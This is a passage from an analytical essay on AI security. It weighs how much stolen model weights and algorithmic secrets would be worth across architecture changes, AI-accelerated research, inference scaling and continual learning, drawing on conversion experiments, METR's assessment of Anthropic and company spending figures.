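A lead also depends on money, chips and data, which a thief doesn't get. The developer also keeps improving its techniques after the theft, so the stolen versions become outdated. Stolen techniques therefore probably lose their value somewhat faster than 0.6 a year, even under continuity.

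### Old weights in a new network

A transformer layer has two main parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. Many proposed successors to the transformer change only the attention, so a developer can copy everything else from an old model, and several groups have tried this.

In *RADLADS*, Goldstein, Alcaide and colleagues (2025) converted models with up to 72 billion weights by replacing all the attention with recurrent parts, which keep only a running summary, as Mamba does. They trained each new part to reproduce the output of the attention it replaced, then trained the whole network to match the old model's predictions, and finally trained it on longer texts. This took 350 to 700 million tokens, less than 0.005% of the number used to train the originals. The share of the original computing power was somewhat larger,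 because the old model had to run alongside the new one for most of the process, but the largest conversion still cost under $2,000.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the converted 72-billion-weight model scored 77.5% and the original 83.4%. Since guessing would score 25%, the converted model kept about 90% of the original's score above chance. Goldstein and colleagues also started the new parts from random numbers instead of copying the old attention weights. The results were worse but surprisingly reasonable, which suggests that most of the knowledge is in the feed-forward networks. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) lists similar results from other groups. The Liger conversion kept 93% of the original's performance with 0.02% of the training tokens, and the Llamba conversion used 0.1% of the original computing power.

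Tests of general knowledge overstate how well these conversions work. A recurrent part has to fit everything it has read into a fixed space, so small errors build up over a long text. Raje, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Attention Linearization*, compared six earlier methods and found that the best kept only 68% of the original model's accuracy at finding information in long texts. Those methods trained the converted model on text it had not written, so it never learned to recover from its own mistakes. Raje and colleagues instead trained it on its own answers, with the original model scoring every token, and kept a quarter of the attention layers. After training on 3 billion tokens, two small converted models matched the originals at finding information and kept 83% and 93% of their scores in mathematical reasoning.

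Chattopadhyay and colleagues converted larger models, with 8 and 32 billion weights, using under 0.5% of the original training tokens. Their 32-billion-weight hybrid beat the original by 3.8 percentage points on reasoning tests, but it had received extra training. When they gave the unconverted transformer the same extra training, the two scored within about 1% of each other. The hybrid could generate text up to 2.3 times as fast as the transformer.

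A model converted to a diffusion model can lose more of its ability when the new design is further from the old. In *Efficient-DLM*, Fu, Whalen and colleagues (2025) started with a model of 1.5 billion weights that averaged 41.8 on six tests of coding and mathematics. They trained one version to write in blocks, filling in the tokens within a block in any order but finishing each block before starting the next. It averaged 38.4. Another version, which could fill in the whole text in any order, averaged 19.3. Both versions were trained on 50 billion tokens, about 0.3% of the number used to train the original model, so the difference comes from the design rather than the amount of training. The second version's weights also changed more during training.

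Converting a model gradually helps preserve what it has learned. Bie and colleagues converted a model with 100 billion weights by enlarging the blocks step by step, and they warn that a direct switch often badly damages this knowledge. Using very little compute also risks lowering the model's quality. *BYOD* (2026) describes conversions that take at most four hours on one rented chip, but the converted models' perplexity (a measure of text quality for which lower is better) was 8.3 to 11.1, compared with 2.2 to 3.0 for the originals.

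*DreamingGoose* (Boesch, Wee and Stranzl, 2026) replaced both attention and left-to-right text generation in existing models. The new models kept part of the old ones' command of language, mostly on text like their training data, but lost all ability to look up something stated earlier in the same text. Special training restored this ability in five of the six main runs, but only for the words used in that training. The experiment used only about 30 million tokens, which may have done as much damage as the size of the change.

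A thief who holds a transformer's weights could therefore move much of the model's ability into a related architecture for a tiny fraction of the original cost. Someone who can only send questions to the model could not do this nearly as well, because copying the feed-forward networks requires the weights. If a close relative replaced the transformer, theft would therefore keep some of its advantage over distillation. But anyone can convert an open-weight model in the same way, so the thief gains only the abilities that the open model lacks.

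However, the converted model starts with only the old model's ability, so it is worth less than the low cost of conversion suggests. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows more than tenfold a year. At that rate, a year-old model took less than a tenth of the effective compute that a new one needs, so starting from it would save a rival at most about a tenth of the new model's training. A thief who wants only the old model's dangerous abilities has no reason to convert it, since the original still runs.

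The converted networks in these experiments all learn by the same algorithm as the originals and store what they learn in similar layers. If models in the next paradigm had no feed-forward networks, or had weights that changed continuously as they ran, there might be nowhere to copy the old weights.

### When transformers replaced LSTMs

The last change of architecture gives a better idea of what happens to the rest of a company's know-how. In 2016 Google Translate began using a large LSTM system. The following year, Ashish Vaswani and colleagues, most of them at Google, introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need*. In English-to-German translation, their smaller model scored 27.3 on BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches human ones. Google's LSTM system had scored 24.6 with about seven times as much training compute.

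The transformer reused much of earlier designs. Other researchers had invented attention in 2014 to help recurrent networks translate long sentences. The transformer also used a standard training algorithm from 2014, an existing way of breaking words into fragments, and the established design of having one part read the input and another write the output. Vaswani and colleagues trained it on ordinary Nvidia chips, using a public collection of translated sentences that LSTM researchers had already used.

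The idea of training a model on large amounts of text and then adapting it to particular tasks also carried over from LSTMs to transformers. In early 2018 two groups showed that it worked well with LSTMs, and that June OpenAI applied it to a transformer in the first of its GPT models. Developers trained transformers from random weights instead of reusing LSTM weights, and software written to run LSTMs lost most of its use. A translation model stolen from Google in 2016 would have had little commercial value by 2019, but Google's collection of translated text would still have been useful.

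The efficiency gained by switching from LSTMs to transformers depends on scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain an earlier estimate that better techniques had made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They could account for a factor of 6,930, most of it from this switch. The transformer's advantage grows with computing power, so small models gained far less. Many of the other techniques they tested gave roughly the same gain at every scale.

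An architecture whose advantage grows with scale is worth much more to a thief with large data centres than to one without. The most valuable secret is also hard to recognise early, because such an architecture may look no better than a dozen others in a small experiment. Google published the transformer, and OpenAI, then a small laboratory, was among the first to find out how far it would scale.

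### Whose skills become obsolete

In *Technological Discontinuities and Organizational Environments* (1986), Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson studied the airline, cement and minicomputer industries from their beginnings to 1980. Some breakthroughs built on what companies already knew, while "competence-destroying" breakthroughs made that knowledge obsolete. Existing companies tended to introduce the first kind, and new companies tended to introduce the second.

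The transformer initially fit the first pattern. It came from Google, an established leader in machine translation, and drew on most of what LSTM researchers knew. But Tushman and Anderson also found that companies that introduced major changes grew faster than others, and Google was slow to benefit. OpenAI, founded in 2015, used the transformer to build the product that made the company famous, and by 2023 all eight inventors of the architecture had left Google. The theory barely covers an industry where the inventor publishes the breakthrough and the staff can take their skills to a competitor.

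The pattern in these three industries suggests that a new AI architecture developed from today's methods would probably come from one of the leading companies, while something like Steven Byrnes's brain-like learning algorithm would more likely come from outside them. If the new paradigm did come from outside, the leaders' secrets would lose much of their value, and the secrets most worth stealing might belong to a small group with hardly any security. Three industries are weak evidence for this, and an AI company can also buy a promising newcomer.

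Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark explained in *Architectural Innovation* (1990) why even modest changes can ruin an experienced company. They distinguished knowledge of a product's parts from knowledge of how the parts work together. They used the term modular innovation for a change that replaces a part but leaves the connections alone, and architectural innovation for one that keeps the parts but changes how they fit together. They studied makers of the machines that print circuit patterns on chips, where one leading company after another lost its position to a new generation of equipment. When Canon brought out an improved machine, engineers at its rival Kasper examined it and dismissed it as a copy of their own. The parts were much the same, but Canon better understood how they affected each other.

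The conversion experiments fit this distinction well. Replacing attention with a recurrent part is a modular change, and the model kept most of its knowledge. Letting a model write in any order changes how the whole network works together, and Fu and colleagues' model lost over half its score. The comparison is loose, since Henderson and Clark were writing about organisations, but it is a reason to examine what a new architecture connects differently as well as how many parts it keeps.

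Their account also explains why staff judgement might mislead after a change. An engineer who has trained transformers for years knows which odd readings during training are harmless and which mean trouble. In a system that works differently, the same readings could mean something else, and the engineer might not notice. A thief who recruited such people or copied their internal guides would inherit the same habits. Those habits would still be very useful to a laggard that wants to catch up on transformers, but they could distract one that hopes to be early with the next paradigm.

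### Secrets first or weights first

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that algorithmic secrets would need the strongest protection years before weights did. He thought that stealing GPT-4 without the methods used to train it would do little for China, and that weights would matter far more once AGI existed. But companies were already developing the methods that would lead to AGI, including whatever came after scaling up language models. He expected these secrets to be worth as much as having ten to a hundred times more computing power. He also thought companies could keep them, because perhaps only a few dozen people needed the details of any one breakthrough, and trading firms already keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation.

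The ten- to hundredfold figure now looks too high. Better techniques make training about three times as efficient each year, so a company would have to keep its techniques secret for about two years to build a tenfold advantage and four years to build a hundredfold one. Open-weight models trail the frontier by about four months in general ability, which is only a 1.4-fold advantage even if techniques explain the whole gap. Aschenbrenner could answer that the gap is small because the secrets leaked, as he had warned they would. Outsiders can't easily tell a leak from an independent discovery, so the small gap doesn't prove him wrong about what well-kept secrets would be worth.

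Aschenbrenner's view of the weights has held up less well. Mythos was dangerous enough in 2026 that Anthropic kept it from the public, long before any company had finished securing its secrets. Waiting for AGI before taking weight security seriously would have been a mistake, although Aschenbrenner urged companies to start preparing immediately because the work takes years.

Miles Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about what to protect. A person can memorise an algorithmic secret and pass it on in a sentence or two, and researchers often move between companies. Brundage suspects that protecting a large share of such secrets would cost too much. Weights are easier to protect because the file is huge and almost nobody needs to handle it directly. A company can let its researchers use a model while strictly limiting the kind and amount of data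 that leaves the data centre. Brundage adds that techniques matter only because they help someone make better weights or use them more effectively, which takes chips. He accepts that some secrets are worth protecting for a time.

Aschenbrenner and Brundage mostly address different questions. Aschenbrenner's argument is about the loss from a leak, and Brundage's is about how much a company can lower the chance of one. The value of protection is the loss multiplied by the reduction in its probability. If a secret is worth three times as much as the weights, but the same money cuts the chance of losing the weights by ten percentage points and the chance of losing the secret by only two, protecting the weights is the better investment.

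Brass-Gershovich and colleagues partly support Brundage on cost. They found no strong link between how valuable a technique is and how easy it is to protect, and they note that the idea behind attention could leak through an overheard phone call. The experts they consulted worried most about people, including employees who talk too freely at conferences or parties. Ordinary precautions against this are cheap. Keeping techniques from a major state could require isolated offices, travel restrictions and strict limits on who may talk to whom. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect this to disrupt research more than equally strong protection for weights would. They suggest that a company might reasonably defend its weights against leading intelligence agencies while defending its techniques only against opportunistic professionals.

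The order Aschenbrenner proposed is also hard to follow in practice. The RAND framework builds security for insights on top of security for weights, so a company that protected its secrets against a major state would have to protect its weights to much the same standard at the same time.

Aschenbrenner's argument is strongest for a small number of secrets, and the forecast helps to identify them. If the current paradigm continues, a hard-to-guess improvement to transformer training will be useful for several generations of models, so it deserves more than routine protection. If a new paradigm is close, that improvement won't be useful for long. The most valuable secret might then be the result of small experiments showing that a new architecture improves faster with scale than the transformer does. A rival with enough chips could act on a one-line summary of that result. At first, though,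 only the people who ran the experiments need to know the result, and a company can keep a secret among a dozen people for a few months much more easily than it can hide a training recipe that hundreds of engineers use every day.

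## Stolen weights as research labour

A thief can also use a stolen model for AI research. The model might help find the transformer's successor, or help copy it after someone else finds it. The weights would then keep some value through a paradigm change, even if the new network reused no part of the old one.

Banerjee imagines that OpenAI has an unreleased GPT-8 that makes its AI research five times as fast. A lagging country that stole GPT-8 could speed up its own research by the same factor, which would make it much easier to overtake the leaders. The argument depends on how much such a model speeds up research, and on how much of that speedup a thief with fewer chips could reproduce. A model that is good at improving transformers may also be of little use for developing a new paradigm to replace them.

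### What the companies have measured

The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, where METR staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen people. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR tracked scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, including those of unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), these scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

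According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the current acceleration in AI progress. METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of it. The benchmarks mostly contain tasks with clear answers, so progress on vaguer work may have sped up less.

The figure of 1.9 also depends on how the data are analysed. Other choices give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the data from public models alone could fit a single jump in ability when Mythos appeared, with the same pace of progress before and after. Such a jump would be poor evidence that AI is speeding up research. The unreleased models make that reading hard to defend, but dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*,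 redrew METR's graph and found that a jump followed by progress at 1.63 times the old pace fits quite well. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

OpenAI measured how often its agents finish assigned research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October they completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Between August and mid-October, the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs and serves models. The low success rate on that code would matter to a thief, who has to get an unfamiliar model running before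 the model can do any research.

OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed what they delegate, so easier assignments could explain some of the rise. Success rates also don't translate directly into a speed-up. If agents do half of a project's work instantly and people do the other half at the old pace, the project goes only twice as fast.

Google DeepMind tracked its own capability index and found no significant speed-up. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes needed a person to steer or contribute. Google credited the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment. A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's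 recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, November 2026). Google may have sped up in the meantime, but an executive's remark in an interview is weaker evidence than a measured trend.

Anthropic and Google both have strong models but report different speed-ups, so some of the speed-up probably comes from how a company organises its research around its models. A thief who takes only the weights would probably gain less, because they wouldn't get the software that manages the agents or the staff who have learned what to delegate.

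Older ways of measuring the effect have become less reliable. METR found in early 2025 that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down by 19%. When it tried to update the result, METR (2026) reported in February, more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Output is easier to measure, but the results are harder to interpret. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, inferred that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's effective output, assuming the code was as good as before. Some of his colleagues disagree. In a survey of AI users, METR (2026) measured speed and value separately, partly because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped.

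### From faster research to a head start

Suppose that a stolen model makes the thief's progress $m$ times as fast for a window of $w$ months. In that time the thief makes $mw$ months of ordinary progress instead of $w$, and gains

$$(m-1)\times w.$$

With $m = 2$ and $w = 3$, the head start is three months. But this assumes that the thief would have no AI help otherwise, which is hardly realistic in 2026. If an open-weight model would already have sped up the thief's progress by a factor of $m_0$, the theft adds only $(m-m_0)\times w$. With $m_0 = 1.5$, the head start is one and a half months.

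The thief's chips reduce the gain further. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much extra research labour would produce METR's result. Companies improve their models through better techniques and more training compute. If each normally supplies half of the progress, techniques must arrive three times as fast to double the total. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally, so the rate of discovery grows with the square root of each. Without more computing power for experiments, discovering techniques three times as fast would take nine times the labour.

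Cotra estimates that AI multiplies research labour by four to nine. She thinks the figure may now be nearer ten, because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic staff informally report about twelve. A survey at OpenAI suggests a much smaller effect. The median researcher there would give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep frontier agents. If 60% of the staff with agents get as much done as the whole staff without them, agents multiply labour by only about 1.7. In Cotra's model, that makes overall progress about 1.15 times as fast, so a thief would gain roughly two weeks of progress over three months. This estimate is probably too low, because people may be reluctant to trade away their colleagues even in a hypothetical question.

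In the same model, a thief with limited computing power gains less. If running the stolen model takes 30% of the thief's chips and the labour still rises ninefold, the thief discovers techniques at $\sqrt{9 \times 0.7} \approx 2.5$ times the ordinary rate. Overall progress is then about 1.75 times as fast, and the head start is 2.3 months instead of three. Having few chips also limits how many copies the thief can run. If those copies only triple the labour and still take 30% of the chips, progress is 1.22 times as fast and the head start is about three weeks.

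Running the model as heavily as the leading companies do is expensive. OpenAI valued the median researcher's use of agents in October at $2,400 a day, at list prices. At that rate, a programme with 500 researchers would use $1.2 million worth a day, or about $108 million over three months. Its real costs would be lower if OpenAI's prices include a large profit, but it would still need enough chips to run the model at that scale.

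| Example | Speed with the stolen model | Speed without it | Window | Head start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No other AI help | 2 | 1 | 3 months | 3 months |
| Good open-weight model available | 2 | 1.5 | 3 months | 1.5 months |
| Few chips, no other AI help | 1.22 | 1 | 3 months | 0.7 months |
| Unreleased model | 2 | 1.5 | 10 months | 5 months |
| Banerjee's GPT-8 | 5 | 1 | 3 months | 12 months |

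The last column shows months of ordinary progress without AI help. The unreleased model's ten-month window comes from the earlier estimate for a private model half a standard deviation better than the best public one. METR's estimate is based partly on unreleased models like this one, which matters a lot because the models that help research most may also have the longest windows.

### Better models, shorter windows

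As AI improves, $m$ rises, but followers with access to good models also catch up sooner. Suppose open-weight developers are three months of ordinary progress behind, and AI speeds them up by the same factor as the thief. The window shrinks to $3/m$ months, so the simple formula gives a head start of

$$(m-1)\times\frac{3}{m} = 3\left(1-\frac{1}{m}\right).$$

If everyone's speed doubles, the thief's head start is a month and a half, and if it triples, the head start is two months. It never reaches three months, however large $m$ becomes. If the followers stay at the old pace, the window remains three months and a model that triples the thief's speed is worth six months. The growing research ability of models therefore raises the value of theft much more if that ability stays inside a few companies than if it spreads quickly.

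A head start can also grow after the window closes. The thief may use the stolen model to build a better one, which does research even faster. Cotra thinks this compounding could be extremely rapid. Tom Davidson is less sure. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he accepts that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled without running short of computing power, which contradicts the strongest claims about that bottleneck. He thinks a bottleneck could still appear later, especially if many useful techniques only emerge at larger scales of training. Anthropic's experience is less reassuring for a thief with a tenth of the chips, who could reach a bottleneck much sooner.

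### The theft in *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025 alongside a separate security forecast. In the scenario, China's leading AI company is about six months behind a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and China has far fewer chips. Chinese intelligence must choose between stealing OpenBrain's current model and waiting for a better one, at the risk that OpenBrain improves its defences first. In February 2027 it steals Agent-2, which triples the pace at which OpenBrain finds better techniques.

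In Cotra's simple model, techniques must advance three times as fast for overall progress to double. By that measure, Anthropic reached roughly Agent-2's level in the autumn of 2026. Mowshowitz likewise puts METR's result several months ahead of the scenario. The relevant models may have existed earlier, since METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

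The scenario's forecasters have since revised their dates in both directions. Before their November 2026 update, even the one who expected AI to replace the best human researchers soonest gave only a 50% chance that this would happen before 2029. The update returned the likely date to 2027, mainly because of an estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research. The new date therefore isn't independent confirmation that stolen models would be useful for research.

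Chinese developers are also closer to the American frontier than the scenario assumed. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind the best public American model when it came out. A Chinese programme would therefore gain less from stealing a public model than the scenario suggests, but it could still gain a great deal from stealing an unreleased one.

### Finding a successor or copying one

These estimates mostly concern research on transformers. Steven Byrnes expects language models to help find a very different successor only in the way that Google or a programming library such as PyTorch would. In *Foom & Doom 1* he says he isn't sure he would care if he were wrong, because his concern is what happens after the discovery. But whether he is right matters a great deal for the value of stolen weights. If he is, a stolen model is just a convenience that saves time on code and reading,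 and models anyone can download offer much of the same help.

Mathematical work from 2026 suggests that comparing model weights with PyTorch understates their value to research, because a model can help overturn a standard assumption in a way that a programming library can't. In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (October 2026), Alman and Vassilevska Williams refute two assumptions that computer scientists had long used to show that other problems are hard. One concerns the time a computer needs to tell whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Researchers had assumed that the exponent in the running time could not fall below 2, and the new algorithm brings it to 1.9992. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, which the two researchers then simplified and strengthened. The speedup is negligible in practice.

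Still, people had stated that problem precisely, and specialists could recognise a correct answer. The same is true of the Riemann hypothesis and the Unique Games Conjecture. But nobody has stated the problem whose solution is the next paradigm. A company could set a narrower one, such as finding a network whose errors fall faster than a transformer's as computing power grows, and let agents run thousands of small experiments. The agents might well find a better architecture, but they seem less likely to find a learning method like Byrnes's, which could need several new ideas before it scored well on anything.

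People at the companies still choose most of the research directions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what the company's agents write, and that people set the research priorities. METR found that AI working on its own could not yet achieve major advances in the core work of training a model, though some researchers saw "signs of life".

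This may be changing. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI's researchers said people came up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but that the company's coding agent, Codex, helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. Such insights go beyond what Byrnes's comparison allows, although they presumably improved the existing recipe instead of replacing it.

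More ideas also require more checking. OpenAI withdrew three of its mathematical manuscripts the day after publishing them because of a sign error, and revised fourteen others. A mathematician can find such a mistake by reading, but testing a proposed learning method usually requires experiments, and a thief with few chips can run only a limited number.

Copying a successor suits today's models much better. Once a company has published a new method, or spies have learned its outline, the thief has a defined task and a result to aim for. Byrnes thinks a single gaming chip might be enough for the training. At his upper estimate of 30 person-years, a team of ten would need three years. If a stolen model quadrupled their labour and experiments didn't hold them up, they would need nine months. An open-weight model that tripled their labour would get them there in a year, so the theft would save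 three months.

That saving depends on when the theft happens. At the rate implied by a 25% chance of displacement within three years, a successor has only about a 2.4% chance of arriving in any given quarter. Open-weight models will probably match a public model stolen today long before a successor arrives, and anyone trying to copy the successor could use those instead. The theft would help far more if the thief held a model that nobody else could use when the new method became known.

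## What the next paradigm's weights would be worth

A company that replaces its transformers will have new weights to protect. Their value will depend on how much they save a thief, how much they cost to run, and how easily someone else could train the same system. The kind of successor therefore matters as much as the chance of getting one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that transformers have a 15% chance of being displaced within three years, and that a successor has a 20% chance of being so cheap to train that guarding its weights is pointless. The chance that a company's weight security becomes useless in that time is then 3%. Doubling either probability would raise it to 6%.

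### When running a model costs more than training it

Reasoning models can often give better answers by writing more first, so a developer can improve a model with more inference compute, the computing power used to run it, as well as with more training. Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, imagined that training stays at about GPT-4's level while the inference compute behind each answer grows a hundredfold. Someone who stole the weights would then save only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which was falling about fourfold a year, and would still have to pay for the inference compute.

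How much the thief saves depends on how many questions the thief asks. In Ord's approximation, training compute is the size of the network times the number of training tokens, and inference compute is the size times the number of tokens it writes. The size cancels out. If the developer trained on $D$ tokens and the thief asks $n$ questions that take $A$ tokens each, the theft saves this share of the total:

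$$\frac{D}{D + nA}.$$

Ord's rough figures for a GPT-4-level model are 10 trillion training tokens and 1,000 tokens per answer.

| Questions the thief asks | Saving at 1,000 tokens per answer | Saving at 100,000 tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 99.9% | 91% |
| 100 million | 99% | 50% |
| 10 billion | 50% | 1% |

Ord's scenario removes almost all of the saving for a thief who wants to run a business on the stolen model. Someone planning an attack needs far fewer answers from the model, so they would still save most of the cost. A shift to inference therefore reduces competitive loss much more than it reduces threshold harm.

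Ord allowed for this in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (October 2025), a revised version that moves the plateau to GPT-5's level. He writes that the value of securing weights would fall only "somewhat". He adds that the shift could help a thief who wants to carry out a few dangerous tasks, because more models can reach the necessary level if their users spend more on each answer.

Some of those models are free to download. By Ord's rule of thumb, a tenfold increase in inference is worth 0.7 of a tenfold increase in training. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, an open-weight model four months behind the frontier has about 2.2 times less, and its user could make up the difference by using three times as much inference compute on each answer. The rule fails for large increases in inference. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training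 Compute Thresholds* finds that returns diminish and that extra tokens eventually stop helping. An attacker still needs better weights for a task that open models can't do with any number of extra tokens.

High running costs may not last either. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies to Ord that the price of reaching a given level of ability drops rapidly. A thief benefits directly from only part of that drop, because better chips and software make the stolen model cheaper to run, but new, smaller models that do the same work are substitutes for it. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so a given amount of computing power could support about 1.8 times as much agent work. *The Epoch Brief* of 1 June 2026 reports Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla's finding that demand for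 tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply, so a thief who has to rent chips might see less of this gain.

Bills can also rise because models are doing bigger jobs. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that a week's work takes more tokens than an hour's, and that a person would also charge more for it. Running AI becomes less worthwhile only if its cost rises relative to what a person would charge for the same task. Redwood suspects that most of the progress in 2025 came from models completing longer tasks at a similar fraction of human cost, though its graphs use made-up data for illustration. If Redwood is right, higher bills would hardly deter a thief, who would get more work for the money.

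A stolen model would add much less to the research labour of a thief with few chips if each answer took a hundred times the compute, because the same chips could run only a hundredth as many copies.

### When the extra computing goes into training

Ord also considered the opposite case, in which developers spend the extra inference during training and store the result in the weights. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way. Its network suggested moves and evaluated positions without searching ahead, and a search program ran the network thousands of times to find better moves. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the search results, which made the next search stronger. After 40 days and 4.9 million games, the network with search was rated 5,185, while the best human players were in the low 3,000s. Without search, the network was rated 3,055, roughly the level of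 a human professional.

Anyone who took that final network could have had professional-level play with almost no compute, because DeepMind had already run the millions of games needed to train it. Stealing a language model trained this way could save just as much. If a developer used a hundred times the original training compute to improve the model this way, and answers stayed at 1,000 tokens, a thief asking ten billion questions would save 99% of the total compute, whereas the saving was 1% when the same hundredfold increase went to answers.

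Ord is unsure whether the method would improve language models much. It might stall quickly, or work only in fields such as mathematics, where a program can check the answers. If it worked, each round could take much less time than training a model from scratch, so a stolen file might fall behind sooner. But companies could improve their models a long way without releasing them, and unreleased models give a thief the longest exclusive window.

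Company accounts for 2025 don't suggest that training had stalled. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion that year on research and training compute and $2.7 billion on inference. Two Chinese companies spent an even larger share of their compute budgets on research, 79% at MiniMax and 95% at Z.ai, according to stock-market filings covering parts of 2025.

Most spending on research compute doesn't go into training the models that companies release. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that final training runs took 9.6% of this spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest paid for experiments, unreleased models and synthetic data, which is training text that other models write. Generating synthetic data is an example of inference during training, but the companies don't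 publish how much they spend on it.

These figures give a rough idea of what a thief would save by stealing Anthropic's 2025 models and serving as many customers as Anthropic did. Anthropic's final training runs cost about $0.4 billion if they took the same share of research compute as OpenAI's. A thief who already knew the recipe would save that amount, or about 13% of the combined cost of training and inference. A thief who would otherwise have to repeat all the research would save 60%.

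Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Sacra, a company that researches private businesses, notes that this includes spending beyond serving customers, so the total can't show whether training or inference grew faster.

Developers appear to be using more inference in training. Ord mentions reports that OpenAI used many runs of its o1 model to produce training data for o3, and that xAI used about as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on its initial training. Grok 4 doesn't seem to have gained much from the reinforcement learning. Still, the evidence fits growth in both training and inference compute better than it fits a plateau in training, so the case for guarding weights has probably not weakened as much as Ord's first scenario would imply.

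### A system that keeps learning in use

Today's models generally stop learning once their developers release them. *I am worried about near-term non-LLM AI developments* describes research on systems that learn from each input as it arrives. In test-time training, for example, part of the system's memory is a small network whose weights store key information from whatever the system reads. Someone who copied the running system would therefore copy some of what its users had shown it. Another method trains a new network for every puzzle, so it accumulates no experience to steal.

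Suppose a law firm used a system that learned this way for a year. Its weights would contain a year's experience of legal work, and probably some of the clients' secrets. A rival couldn't get the same experience just by buying more chips. It would also need similar clients and enough time to learn from them, so the exclusive window could be much longer. Much of the harm from a theft would fall on the clients, so a developer that counted only its own losses would spend too little on protection.

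The stolen copy could also keep learning. If it improves at a rate $g_s$ and its rivals at a rate $g$, the decay rate in Zhang and colleagues' demand formula becomes

$$d = \theta(1-s)(g-g_s),$$

where $s$ is the copy's market share and $\theta$ is buyers' sensitivity to ability. At today's pace, a fixed model loses half its share in about 13 weeks. A copy that improved half as fast as its rivals would take 26.

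The number of files that need guarding depends on the system's design. *Foom & Doom 1* lists advantages that future systems could have over people, including the ability to merge what separate copies have learned. A developer that merged all its customers' copies would have one extremely valuable file. If the copies stayed separate, there could be thousands of less valuable files, some of them on customers' own computers. The system could also keep its experience as notes outside the network. A thief who took only the weights would then get a capable system without that experience, so the developer would have to guard the notes as well.

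Continual learning would make it harder to decide which models need strong protection. Developers such as Google tie their security standards to the abilities a model shows in tests. Byrnes points out that a system that keeps learning might fail to understand something during a test and work it out later. A thief could take a copy that had seemed harmless and let it learn until it became dangerous. Developers would have to base security on what a system might learn, which is much harder to measure than what it can already do.

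### A successor that still needs a data centre

If the next architecture needs as much computing power as the transformer, its weights will also be expensive to reproduce, so protection will keep its value. Companies can keep most of the defences they build now, because isolated machines, limits on outgoing data and checks on staff work whatever the architecture.

The new weights would be worth most to a thief while few people knew how to train such a system. Denain and Wu suggest that a competitor who learns what works at the frontier could reproduce the results for a fraction of the original cost. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and about $500 million on final training runs. A rival that had to discover the method might therefore spend up to ten times as much as one that already knew it, though some of the $5 billion must have gone into research for later models.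 Once the method leaked, more rivals could afford to train their own systems, so protecting the weights would achieve less.

There is little evidence that followers save money in this way. They should be able to spend less on experiments and use a larger share of their research compute for final training runs. MiniMax fits that prediction, but Z.ai uses about the same share for final runs as OpenAI, and three companies are too few to draw a conclusion.

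In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes estimates that changes to the core learning algorithm have brought perhaps a tenfold gain since 2018, after a huge improvement from the transformer. If a new paradigm followed the same pattern, its first developers would already know most of what made its core algorithm better, and a leak in the first few months would do more damage than a later one.

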